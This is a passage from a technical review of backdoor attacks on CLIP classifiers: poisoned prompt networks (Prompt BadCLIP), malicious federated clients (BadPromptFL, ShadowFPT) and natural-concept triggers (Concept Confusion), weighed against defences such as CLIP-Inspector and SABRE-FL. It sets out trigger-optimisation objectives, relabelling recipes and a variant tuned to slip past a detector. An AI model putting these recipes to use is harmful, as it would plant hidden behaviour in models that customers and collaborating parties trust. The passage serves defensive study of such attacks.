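Bai and colleagues also varied the set-up. With one training picture per class, the combined ASR for seen and unseen classes was 88.25% on Caltech101 and 98.01% on a dataset of car models. With four per class, it exceeded 98% on all three datasets tested. The results changed little when they replaced the vision transformer with a ResNet-50 or used 8 or 16 context vectors instead of four. The attack also worked on two versions of OpenCLIP, with ASRs of 98.81% and 99.90%. In a retrieval test, where the model returns text for a query picture, it succeeded for 98.3% of noisy pictures.

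The trigger is hard to see. Clean and noisy versions of the same picture averaged 0.964 on a standard index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. However, all the tests add the noise digitally. A change of at most 4 brightness levels in 255, specified pixel by pixel, is unlikely to survive printing and photographing, so this trigger suits an attacker who submits image files rather than one who puts stickers on objects.

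### Transfer to other datasets

A provider may not know what the customer will classify. To test this case, Bai and colleagues trained the network and the noise on ImageNet only and then applied both to the ten other datasets. The ASR was 100% on nine of them and 99.77% on the tenth. Average clean accuracy was 65.31%, close to CoCoOp's 65.74%. The ASR was between 99.70% and 100% on four variants of ImageNet, one of which consists of sketches.

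These figures are even higher than those within a single dataset, probably because ImageNet has far more training pictures. The target is the first class of the training set, which for ImageNet is the tench, a freshwater fish, so the testers have to add "tench" to the list of classes for cars, textures or satellite images. A customer sorting cars has no reason to do that, and the classifier can't choose a class that isn't on its list. The transfer results show that the noise and the network together produce the target answer for almost any picture when the target is listed. Bai and colleagues don't test whether the attack would also cause wrong answers when it isn't.

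### The comparison with BadEncoder

Bai and colleagues argue that BadEncoder, which alters the image encoder itself, needs far more data than their prompt-learning attack. They compared the two on STL10, with a ResNet-50 encoder, 16 labelled images per class and "truck" as the target. BadEncoder also used a varying number of unlabelled images.

| Attack | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
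|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 50,000 from STL10 | 94.83 | 99.96 |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 from STL10 | 94.74 | 92.47 |
| BadEncoder | 1,000 from STL10 | 94.01 | 17.39 |
| BadEncoder | 5,000 house numbers | 91.33 | 11.45 |
| Prompt BadCLIP | none | 95.13 | 98.57 |

STL10 has ten classes, so random guessing would pick "truck" 10% of the time. Against that baseline, BadEncoder hardly works with 1,000 pictures or with pictures of the wrong kind. The claim about data is therefore sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on the attacker. Unlabelled pictures are easy to obtain, and with enough of them BadEncoder has the slightly higher ASR.

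BadEncoder's backdoor stays in the image encoder whatever the victim builds on top of it, whereas Prompt BadCLIP works only as long as the victim keeps the supplied prompt network. Bai and colleagues write that BadEncoder can't generalise to unseen classes because it relies on a classifier trained for one task. That is true of their experiment on STL10, but BadEncoder had already worked on CLIP in zero-shot classification, which uses no such classifier.

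On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Prompt BadCLIP reached 67.10% clean accuracy and an ASR of 98.75%, both higher than in the CLIP model that Bansal and colleagues had fine-tuned on patched images. But only Prompt BadCLIP learned from labelled ImageNet images, so the difference in clean accuracy is weak evidence about the attacks.

### Six defences with other attacks in mind

Bai and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and Channel Lipschitzness pruning in the main paper and four more defences in an appendix. Only one of the six, CleanCLIP, was designed for CLIP, and none was designed for prompt learning.

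Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is suspiciously easy to reach. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so that a small change to any picture is enough to send it to the target class. For each class $c$, the method searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ by solving

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(c,F(x')\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1,\qquad x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,
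$$

where $F$ is the classifier and $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from $c$. A mask value of 1 replaces a pixel completely, and 0 leaves it alone. The second term keeps the mask small. Let $s_c$ be the total size of the mask for class $c$ and MAD the median distance of these sizes from their own median. The method then computes an anomaly index,

$$
\frac{|s_c-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}},
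$$

and treats a class as infected if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is unusually small. In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2. The triggers there were squares or watermarks that covered between about 1% and 7% of the picture.

Prompt BadCLIP's noise covers the whole picture and changes each pixel very little. A search that penalizes mask area tends instead to change a few pixels a lot. It can therefore miss the real trigger and find patterns of similar size for many classes, so that no class stands out. On Caltech101, the backdoored model had very low anomaly scores, much like clean CLIP. (Bai and colleagues state the rule backwards, saying that an anomaly index below 2 indicates a backdoor, but they interpret their result by the original rule.) The failure isn't limited to Caltech101, since an adapted Neural Cleanse identified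 the target in only one of the ten Prompt BadCLIP models trained for *CLIP-Inspector*.

Channel Lipschitzness pruning needs no pictures at all. A channel is one of the feature detectors in a layer of the network, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in the input. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, argued that a channel which detects a small trigger must have a large constant, because it turns a small change in the picture into a strong signal. The exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

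$$
\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\text{Lip}}\le\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big),
$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the most that the weight matrix $W$ can stretch any vector. All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so it is enough to compare the values of $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$. The method removes every channel whose value exceeds the layer's average by more than $u$ standard deviations. In a small classifier with a patch backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that the channels which reacted most to the trigger usually had high bounds too.

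This pruning could remove Prompt BadCLIP's backdoor only with a large loss of clean accuracy, probably because the attack never changed the encoders. Their most sensitive channels are the ones CLIP learned from 400 million ordinary image-text pairs, so deleting them damages recognition of clean images. The weights that link the noise to the target are all in the prompt network, and Bai and colleagues don't say whether they pruned that part. They write that the backdoor disappears when $u>3$, but also that a smaller $u$ removes more channels, so the inequality is probably reversed.

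The appendix reports three methods that retrain the model, again on Caltech101. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model towards weights that can change slightly with little effect on performance.

| Defence | ASR, seen (%) | ASR, unseen (%) | Clean accuracy, seen (%) | Clean accuracy, unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 93.4 |
| CleanCLIP | 89.2 | 86.6 | 97.7 | 95.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.9 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
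| FT-SAM | 99.1 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 95.5 |

CleanCLIP does best, but its ASR is still almost 90%, so it offers no real protection. It is hard to say more because the appendix doesn't include details of which weights each method updates. If these defences retrained the encoders and not the prompt network, they changed the part of the model that did not contain the backdoor. The sixth defence, TeCo, tests individual images by checking whether the model's predictions are equally robust to different kinds of image corruption. Its AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

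The evidence for the appendix's claim that Prompt BadCLIP resists "existing defenses" is limited. It comes from tests on a single dataset, mostly of defenses designed for patch triggers or damaged encoders. BDetCLIP later detected the same attack well.

### What remains without the supplied prompts

If the customer deletes the prompt network and goes back to "a photo of a dog", the model is again OpenAI's CLIP, with nothing of the attack left in its weights. The noise can still move the image vector, but the text vectors no longer respond to it. Any effect the noise still has is that of an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input that fools a model nobody has tampered with.

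Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, that an attacker has to inject a backdoor into the model, whereas an adversarial attack can succeed without modifying it. They also say that adversarial changes work only on the image they were made for, but Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, constructed single noise patterns that mislead many unmodified CLIP encoders on many different pictures and tasks. Their noise may change each colour value by up to 12 levels out of 255, three times Prompt BadCLIP's limit. Attackers also optimise Prompt BadCLIP's noise against CLIP's real image encoder, so it could in principle have some of the same effects.

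Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often the noise alone fools clean CLIP. A simple test would be to add the finished noise to the test pictures and classify them with hand-written prompts, or with a CoCoOp network trained on clean data. BadEncoder's results on house numbers showed how much this baseline can matter.

During the warm-up, the attackers train the noise against frozen encoders and a random prompt network, before planting any backdoor. The noise is only an adversarial perturbation at that stage. Its success rate at the end of the warm-up would have shown how much room the backdoor had to improve the attack, but Bai and colleagues don't report it.

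The indirect evidence favours the backdoor. With fixed prompts, the noise can act only through the clean image encoder, and it reached the target only 2.21% of the time on unseen classes. The attackers trained this noise separately, together with the fixed prompts, so it differs from the noise in the main attack. Still, a customer's hand-written prompts are closer to this case than to the seen-class result of 95.31%, because they haven't been trained to work with the noise.

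Bai and colleagues found that accuracy and ASR stay almost the same when they lower the noise limit from 4 levels to 1. This also suggests that the network has learned to recognise the trigger, because an adversarial perturbation generally becomes much weaker as the limit shrinks, while a network can recognise a learned pattern even when it is very faint.

*CLIP-Inspector* comes closest to a direct measurement. It searches for new noise patterns within the same limit of 4 levels. On a backdoored Caltech101 model, the pattern it found for the target class worked on 94.74% of pictures. On a clean model with the same kind of prompt network, the pattern found for that class worked on only 7.51%. The figures imply that another class in the clean model reached about 34%, so noise of this strength can work even without a backdoor. The search took only about 32 steps per class, and a longer one might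 find stronger patterns in the clean model.

Overall, Prompt BadCLIP is mostly a backdoor, with an adversarial component of unknown size. (Triggers that leave the pixels unchanged, such as the presence of water in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), have no such component.) A customer should therefore be able to remove most of the threat by replacing the prompt network. Going back to hand-written prompts would lower accuracy on the classes in the training data by about ten points, judging by the averages over the 11 datasets. Training a clean CoCoOp network on the same 16 pictures per class would not lower accuracy, but it requires the hardware and expertise the customer didn't want to pay for. A linear probe on the image vectors would also bypass the supplied prompts.

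A customer who reaches the model only through the provider's interface has none of these options, because the provider chooses the prompts. To the extent that the noise works on clean CLIP, neither new prompts nor methods that look for a backdoor in the weights are a reliable remedy. The customer would need a model that resists adversarial noise in general.

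## Detecting prompt backdoors and their spread in federated learning

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal et al., April 2026) is designed to test a purchased prompt network for backdoors, for customers who would rather keep the network than replace it. Detection is harder in federated learning, where many parties train one set of prompts together and any of them might plant a backdoor.

### Why checks on the encoder miss the backdoor

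DECREE inspects only the image encoder and InverTune retrains only the encoder's neurons, but Prompt BadCLIP does not change the encoder. Its backdoor is in the prompt network and shows only in the output of the complete classifier.

Neural Cleanse tests the complete classifier, but it sets no limit on how much a pixel may change, so it can find a working pattern for almost any class. On Caltech101, the pattern it found for the target class worked on 99.49% of images in a model with Prompt BadCLIP and on 99.64% in a clean model. Only the size of the pattern could then reveal the backdoor, and that test fails when the trigger is faint noise.

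### How CLIP-Inspector works

The auditor needs the full model (including the prompt network), a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures. The pictures don't have to resemble the customer's. Jindal and colleagues took theirs from Open Images, a public collection, and left out any that showed the candidate classes. These out-of-distribution pictures are suitable because Prompt BadCLIP's noise works on almost any picture. With pictures from the customer's own dataset, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers rose only from 95.3% to 98.6%.

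For each candidate class $c$, the search runs as follows.

1. Start with random noise $\delta_c$ that changes each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255.
2. Add the noise to a batch of 32 pictures and compute the similarity $s_k(x+\delta_c)$ between each noisy picture and the prompt for every class $k$.
3. Adjust the noise to lower the loss

$$
L(\delta_c)=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\Big[s_c(x+\delta_c)-\max_{k\neq c}s_k(x+\delta_c)\Big],
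$$

where $B$ is the batch. The loss falls as class $c$ pulls ahead of its strongest competitor.

4. Cut back any change above 4 levels and go on to the next batch. The search stops after one pass through the pictures, or 32 steps.
5. Add the finished noise to a separate set of pictures and record the ASR, here the share that the model assigns to class $c$.

A backdoor makes this search unusually easy, so the target class should combine a high ASR with a low average loss. The method gives each class the score

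$$
S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c),
$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the class lies above the average of all candidate classes. It then standardises these scores in the same way and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. The class with that score is the suspected target.

A threshold of 2 looks too low. If the scores of 50 classes followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 in about two thirds of clean models. An extra rule, mentioned only briefly in the supplement, probably prevents most of these false alarms by discarding any class whose reconstructed trigger works on fewer than half of the pictures. No trigger found in the clean Caltech101 model reached that level. The published algorithm omits this rule, so implementing the algorithm as written may produce many more false alarms.

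### Detection rates, false alarms and cost

For each of ten datasets, Jindal and colleagues trained one clean prompt network and four backdoored ones, 50 in total. The four attacks were Prompt BadCLIP and three older ones adapted to prompt learning: WaNet, Blended (which adds visible noise), and SIBA (which faintly changes about 3% of the pixels).

CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. It flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and identified the right target in 37. It missed Prompt BadCLIP on satellite images and WaNet on textures. Its AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones was 0.973, compared with 0.687 for Pixel Backdoor, a related method that counts altered pixels, and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing.

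One of the ten clean models, trained on aircraft types, caused a false alarm. Ten models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, and the result is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to above 40%. The rate matters because most delivered models are presumably clean. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor and the false-alarm rate were 10%, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

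All three errors occurred on datasets whose classes CLIP has trouble telling apart. Faint noise can probably move pictures between such classes even without a backdoor, so the target class stands out less. Jindal and colleagues reply that nobody would bother to backdoor a model with such low accuracy. Their argument isn't convincing for satellite images, where the backdoored model reached 91.40% accuracy on the classes it was trained on.

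A scan of 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100 GPU, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Pixel Backdoor. However, the 50 candidates in these tests always included the true target. An auditor who doesn't know the target has to search every class, which means 20 times as many searches for all of ImageNet. Using 100 images instead of 1,000 also reduced the average success rate of the triggers reconstructed from Prompt BadCLIP models from 95% to 60%, and on one dataset it fell to 1%.

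The search can identify a backdoor's target without reproducing the real trigger. It did so in all ten Blended models, although Blended changes the pixels at least ten times as much as the search allows. It also worked on three models with a Blended-style backdoor in the image encoder. Jindal and colleagues did not test an optimised patch such as the one in dual-embedding BadCLIP. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* had already demonstrated a backdoor on CLIP with a semantic trigger, meaning an ordinary visual feature, in 2025, although Jindal and colleagues write that nobody had yet done so. It is unclear whether a search for faint noise would find such a backdoor.

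### An attack adapted to the detector

Jindal and colleagues also tested a version of Prompt BadCLIP that responds only to its exact noise pattern. During training, the network learns to correctly classify images with slightly altered noise, which should leave fewer similar patterns to guide a search for the trigger. This restriction lowered the average ASR from above 96% to 64.07% on seen classes and 48.02% on unseen ones.

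They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten adapted models. One of the two failures was on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, where they discarded the score because the reconstructed trigger worked on only 30.96% of pictures. By the same rule, they should have discarded the score for textures, where the trigger worked on 31.54%, leaving seven detections. The paper concludes that any adaptation to avoid detection would inevitably weaken the attack. Testing one adaptation can't establish that, but it does show that the most obvious way to avoid detection weakens the attack substantially.

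### Repairing the model

The reconstructed trigger can also help remove the backdoor. The defender adds it to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the prompt network on them for a few steps. Unlike detection, this requires labelled images, but the customer should have some because they supplied the training data.

| Extra training on | ASR, Prompt BadCLIP (%) | ASR, average of all attacks (%) | Clean accuracy, average (%) |
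|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before repair) | 99.0 | 84.4 | 80.6 |
| Clean pictures only | 85.2 | 64.6 | 81.4 |
| Pictures with random noise | 73.3 | 52.7 | 81.0 |
| Pictures with the trigger found for a wrong class | 60.3 | 47.0 | 80.3 |
| Pictures with the trigger found for the suspected target | 7.6 | 6.1 | 80.8 |

The averages include the adapted attack. The controls show that the repair depends on finding the right class and that extra training alone would not have been enough. An ASR of 7.6% is still too high for uses such as controlling access to a building. A customer with the labelled pictures and enough computing power would be safer training a new prompt network from scratch.

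### Training prompts together

Federated learning allows several parties, called clients, to train a model without handing over their data. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *PromptFL*, applied it to prompts for CLIP. Every client holds the same frozen CLIP. In round $r$, a central server sends out the current context vectors $p^{(r)}$, each client $i$ trains them on its private pictures, and the server averages the $N$ results:

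$$
p^{(r+1)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{(r)}.
$$

Clients and the server exchange only the prompts, which greatly reduces traffic. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) reports 600 MB for PromptFL, compared with 40 GB for federated training of a whole model.

Averaging dilutes an attack. If one client in 20 shifts its vectors, the average moves by only a twentieth as much. But the honest clients have no images with the trigger, so nothing in their training directly opposes the backdoor, and the malicious client can shift its vectors again in every round. It can also keep improving the trigger, which never passes through the server.

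### BadPromptFL: several clients share a trigger

In *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a group of malicious clients works together. Each controls its own data, local training and uploaded prompts, but cannot alter the encoders or the other clients. Each client alternates between training the prompts on clean and triggered images and adjusting the trigger, a faint noise pattern, so that the embeddings of triggered images move closer to the target's text embedding.

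After each round, the malicious clients privately average their triggers, so the prompts they upload all reinforce the same backdoor association. These effects add up when the server averages the prompts. In most tests, the attack success rate (ASR) was already high after 10 to 20 of the 100 rounds.

ASR is the share of triggered test images that the model wrongly assigns to the target class. With a ViT-B/16 encoder and similar data on every client, ASR averaged 82.9% over eight datasets, from 63.26% on pet breeds to 97.49% on satellite images. Clean accuracy averaged 81.6%, compared with 81.8% without an attack. When each client held different classes, the average ASR rose to 88.0%. The clean accuracies reported for honest training in that setting look unreliable. For two datasets they are identical to those of CLIP without any further training, and on flowers the attacked model appears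 to be 23 points more accurate than the honestly trained one.

Zhang and colleagues don't state the share of malicious clients behind these main results. In a separate test, they varied that share from 10% to 40%, and the ASR approached 100% in most cases once the share exceeded 20%.

The experiments tested four defences on the server. MKrum keeps the updates that lie closest to the majority, and differential privacy adds random noise to the prompt gradients. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. Multi Metric combines several measures of how unusual an update is. The table gives averages over five datasets, calculated from the published results.

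| Defence | ASR, ResNet-50 (%) | ASR, ViT-B/16 (%) | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 (%) | Clean accuracy, ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 91.4 | 90.8 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| MKrum | 89.0 | 92.0 | 78.2 | 81.8 |
| Differential privacy | 59.6 | 64.3 | 57.5 | 60.5 |
| FoolsGold | 28.7 | 34.6 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Multi Metric | 89.0 | 28.8 | 74.2 | 81.3 |

CLIP without any prompt training scores 58.3% and 64.3% on the same datasets. Differential privacy and FoolsGold therefore leave the clients with a classifier that is backdoored and less accurate than the one they started with. Multi Metric is the only defence that substantially reduces the ASR with an acceptable loss of accuracy, and it does so only with the vision transformer, where the ASR fell below 7% on three of the five datasets.

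Three defences applied to the finished model or its inputs did no better. Neural Cleanse gave all four tested models anomaly scores below its detection threshold of 2. STRIP could not distinguish triggered images from clean ones, and Channel Lipschitzness pruning removed the backdoor only when it also ruined accuracy on clean images.

### ShadowFPT: one client and a stronger trigger

*ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, October 2026) needed only one malicious client among 20. Like a malicious client in BadPromptFL, that client controls its own data, training and uploaded prompts, and it knows the frozen encoder. The trigger, however, is a visible patch covering about 2% of the image, and the attacker trains it on the encoder before federated training begins.

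Let $b$ be the patch, $z^{*}$ the average text embedding of ordinary captions for the target class, $h_l$ the image features in layer $l$ of the encoder, and $\mu_l$ their average over real pictures of the target. The patch minimises

$$
\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x\oplus b),z^{*}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac1K\sum_{l}\Big(1-\mathrm{sim}\big(h_l(x\oplus b),\mu_l\big)\Big)\Big],
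$$

where $K$ is the number of layers used. The first term moves patched pictures towards the target's captions. The second makes them resemble real pictures of the target inside the encoder as well as at its output. Dual-embedding BadCLIP optimises its patch in a similar way, but its attacker then retrains the encoders. In ShadowFPT, the malicious client adapts the patch to the current prompts in each round and trains its own prompts to respond to it.

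The backdoor survives averaging because much of it relies on the patch's effect on the frozen encoder, which every client shares and the server never updates. The prompts therefore need only a small change. In a plot of the uploaded prompts, those from the malicious client lay close to the centre of the honest clients' prompts, while those from older attacks stood out.

Zhai and colleagues tested plain averaging and eight defences (Krum, TrimmedMean, Bucketing, LaSA, FoolsGold, FLTrust, FLAME and CRFL) on three datasets, with learned prompts in the text encoder, the image encoder or both. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The stronger version of the attack, which trains the trigger patch on public ImageNet pictures, had an average ASR between 96.63% (under Krum) and 98.30% (under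 plain averaging). The best rival attack under each aggregation rule reached between 13.17% and 60.93%.

The clean accuracy is harder to judge because there is no result for a model without an attack. On average, it was 1.71 percentage points below that of the strongest rival attack under each defence, and the gap was 5.78 points with text prompts on flowers.

The evaluations of the two attacks share three datasets and an encoder. The table compares the attacks under plain averaging, with learned text prompts and different classes on each client.

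| | BadPromptFL | ShadowFPT |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | A colluding group, 10% to 40% where stated | One of 20 (5%) |
| Trigger | Faint noise over the whole picture | Visible patch |
| ASR, Caltech101 (%) | 92.17 | 92.41 |
| ASR, flowers (%) | 95.45 | 100.0 |
| ASR, human actions (%) | 95.35 | 99.97 |
| Clean accuracy, Caltech101 (%) | 95.13 | 92.90 |
| Clean accuracy, flowers (%) | 94.76 | 63.12 |

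ShadowFPT gets similar or better results from far fewer malicious clients, but its trigger is much easier to see. Its federated training also ran for 20 rounds instead of 100. The 63.12% on flowers is below the 71.30% that Zhang and colleagues report for CLIP without any training, so clients would have had little reason to use these prompts. Nobody has shown that one client in 20 could do as much damage to a well-trained model.

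FoolsGold cut the ASR of BadPromptFL to about a third with either encoder, but the ASR of ShadowFPT stayed at 96.94%. This is probably because FoolsGold flags clients that resemble one another, and ShadowFPT has only one attacker.

Unlike most of the attack papers, *ShadowFPT* tests the trigger without the backdoor. On Caltech101 with text prompts, the patch alone had an average ASR of 49.75% when no client poisoned the prompts. A random patch with poisoned prompts reached 21.32%, and the full attack reached 90.36%. About half of the effect therefore comes from an adversarial patch that also works on unpoisoned prompts, so defences that filter the clients' updates cannot remove this part. The true share may be higher, because the test apparently left out the step that adapts the patch to the current prompts.

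### SABRE-FL: checking embeddings as well as prompts

In *SABRE-FL* (June 2025), which predates both attacks, Khan, Chandio and Anwar proposed that each client send the server the image embeddings of its training pictures along with its prompts. A noise trigger has to shift these embeddings to have any effect, so Khan and colleagues reasoned that a detector could learn to recognise the shift.

The server trains the detector in advance on Caltech101. It adds noise triggers to some of the pictures, passes all of them through CLIP's image encoder and trains a small neural network $D$ to output 1 for an embedding with a trigger and 0 for one without. During federated training, the server gives client $k$, which has sent embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_{n_k}$, the score

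$$
S_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k}D(z_j).
$$

It then drops the $m$ clients with the highest scores and averages the prompts of the rest. Here $m$ is the assumed number of malicious clients, so the server has to know it or guess an upper limit.

Khan and colleagues tested this on their own federated version of Prompt BadCLIP, with 25% malicious clients. Each malicious client trains its own trigger, and this lack of coordination may be why the attack is weaker than BadPromptFL on most datasets. ASR here is measured on all triggered test pictures, including those that already show the target, so even with a perfect defence it would remain at a few per cent on datasets with few classes.

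| Dataset | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, FLAME (%) | ASR, SABRE-FL (%) | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | Clean accuracy, SABRE-FL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 77.9 | 76.6 |
| Pet breeds | 16.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| Textures | 34.8 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 65.6 | 64.9 |
| Aircraft | 93.9 | 16.4 | 7.6 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Food | 20.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 90.0 | 90.6 |

SABRE-FL's detector was not trained on any of these five datasets, but it classified over 90% of their embeddings correctly. It worked about as well when Khan and colleagues trained it on flowers instead of Caltech101. But FLAME, which clusters the updates, clips them and adds noise, already provides most of the protection without using embeddings. SABRE-FL is clearly better than FLAME only on the aircraft dataset.

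Khan and colleagues tested the detector on new datasets, but only with the type of trigger it was trained on. They varied the strength of the noise and never tried a patch or another attack's trigger. The results also worsen when clients hold very different mixes of classes. In the most uneven setting, SABRE-FL reduced the ASR on food only from 56.7% to 37.3%, and the ASR on aircraft was higher with the defence (89.6%) than without it (81.3%). The detector may be flagging unusual data as poisoned.

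A more basic weakness is that the server can't check where the embeddings come from. SABRE-FL works only if malicious clients send the embeddings of the pictures they trained on, and they have good reason to send others. Khan and colleagues don't discuss this.

Zhai and colleagues cite SABRE-FL among the defences whose assumptions ShadowFPT undermines, but they did not test it. The nine aggregation rules they tested all work on the uploaded prompts. SABRE-FL might do better than these rules because it is designed to detect shifts in image embeddings, and ShadowFPT's patch shifts them a long way. However, its detector was trained to recognise faint noise, and every client in the ShadowFPT experiments held different classes. Zhai and colleagues are right that checking prompts alone is not enough, but their results don't show that checking embeddings would fail.

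### What the defender needs to see

In the outsourced setting, the auditor needs the complete model. CLIP-Inspector adjusts its noise using gradients through the prompt network and both encoders, so it can't run on a model that the provider offers only through an interface. It doesn't need the training data or an example of the trigger.

In federated learning, the server normally sees only the prompts. With this information, Multi Metric limited BadPromptFL in some cases, but none of the tested rules stopped ShadowFPT. SABRE-FL needs every client to report its embeddings honestly, and sharing them weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. Khan and colleagues argue that CLIP's embeddings reveal little about individual pictures, while *TrustCLIP* (2026) describes CLIP's features as especially easy to turn back into images. That claim concerns the features for each part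 of a picture, however, and SABRE-FL uses a single vector for the whole picture, which should reveal less.

The server could also test the averaged prompts instead of the clients. Using its copy of CLIP, it could run a trigger search on public pictures without seeing anyone's data. Neural Cleanse's trigger search failed on BadPromptFL, and Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector only on models that a single provider had trained. With ShadowFPT, the patch would still affect the frozen encoder even if the server found and removed the poisoned prompts. To stop that, whoever runs the classifier would have to examine the incoming pictures.

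## Ordinary visual concepts as triggers in CLIP classifiers

The Concept Confusion attack (C²) uses a concept that a photograph may already contain, such as water, as its trigger, so the attacker adds nothing to the picture. The backdoored model assigns the target class to pictures in which the concept is strong enough. Defences that examine incoming pictures work best when the attacker has added something to them. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), Hu and colleagues report that C² withstands five defences that stop a standard patch almost completely. This is expected for some of those defences, but the best-known result may also count pictures that already belonged to the target class.

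### Scoring a picture for a concept

CLIP's image encoder has no output labelled "water", so the attacker needs a way to measure it. Hu and colleagues mainly use a technique called TCAV. It starts from 50 pictures that show water and 50 random ones that don't, and passes them all through the image encoder $f$. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of vectors. The direction at right angles to that boundary, written $w_k$ for concept $k$, is where the encoder "keeps" water. The score of a new picture is

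$$
q_k(x)=\frac{f(x)\cdot w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert^2}.
$$

A picture of a lake should score high and a picture of a desk low. The formula ignores where the boundary lies, so it only ranks pictures by how far they lie in the direction of the water concept. One picture will rank first even if none of them shows water.

Hu and colleagues also tried two scoring methods borrowed from concept bottleneck models. These models first turn an image into a list of concept scores $q(x)$, then predict the class from those scores alone, $\hat y=h(q(x))$. For example, a bird classifier might score "needle-shaped bill" and "spotted breast" before predicting the species. People like these models because they can read the scores and correct a wrong one.

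The original design needs concept labels for every training picture. The label-free variant has a language model list the likely concepts for each class and uses CLIP to score how strongly each picture shows them. The semi-supervised variant has concept labels for some pictures and estimates the missing labels from similar pictures. C² uses only the scoring step from these models, and the classifier it attacks has no bottleneck. The choice of method made little difference. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 95.7% for all ten concepts tested with each of the three methods.

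CAT, a close relative of C², does attack concept bottleneck models. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026) overwrite some of the concept labels on the poisoned training images, for example 20 of 116 bird attributes, with a fixed pattern. They also relabel these images as the target class but don't alter the images themselves. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the stronger version had an ASR of 93.01%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.70% to 75.53%.

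That ASR is for an attacker who can write the pattern directly into the concept scores at test time, but a real attacker can only supply a picture. When Lai and colleagues trained a second network to alter pictures so that the model would detect the pattern in them, the ASR fell to 53.29%. Both figures count only test pictures from outside the target class.

### What the attention heads show

C² uses a single naturally occurring concept as its trigger, whereas CAT uses an artificial combination of concept values. The idea for C² came from a study of older backdoors, in which Hu and colleagues examined CLIP's attention heads, the components of a vision transformer that gather information from different parts of a picture. Some heads specialise in a recognisable property such as colour or location. From the concepts linked to these heads, they concluded that ordinary triggers already work by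 changing which concepts are active inside the model. If so, an attacker might use a concept directly as the trigger instead of a patch.

This is a reasonable source of inspiration but weak evidence that the concepts caused the wrong answer. A concept score is a linear function of the image vector, so almost any trigger that moves the vector also changes some concept scores, whether or not those changes cause the error. Testing for causation would require restoring the original concepts in a patched picture and checking whether the right answer came back.

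In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split the image vector into the contributions of the model's components. They found that patches mainly affect attention heads, while faint changes to the whole picture mainly affect the other type of layer, the multi-layer perceptrons. Attention heads therefore explain patches better than they explain triggers like WaNet's warping. The affected heads were concentrated in the last layer, where some heads kept their normal roles. Neither finding shows whether a natural concept would make a good trigger, which can only be tested by running the attack.

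### Relabelling the top 1%

The attacker scores every training picture for the chosen concept and gives the highest-scoring ones the label of the target class $c^{*}$:

$$
y'(x)=\begin{cases}c^{*} & \text{if } q_k(x)\ge\sigma,\\ y(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

In the main experiments, the threshold $\sigma$ selects the top 1%, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. (The supplement lists the poisoning rate as 99%, presumably meaning the 99th percentile.) The attacker then fine-tunes a classification layer and the last layers of the image encoder on the relabelled data. The victim model does not use the text encoder, so it is an ordinary classifier built on CLIP's image features.

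C² relabels every training picture above the threshold $\sigma$ because pictures with the trigger feature but the correct label would weaken the shortcut. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which plants backdoors in other image classifiers by changing labels alone, describes this effect. Pictures just below $\sigma$, however, show the concept almost as strongly and keep their true labels. The model therefore learns something closer to "more water than in 99% of the training pictures" than to "water", and an ordinary photograph of a river might not be enough to trigger the backdoor. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept threshold against models that generate text.

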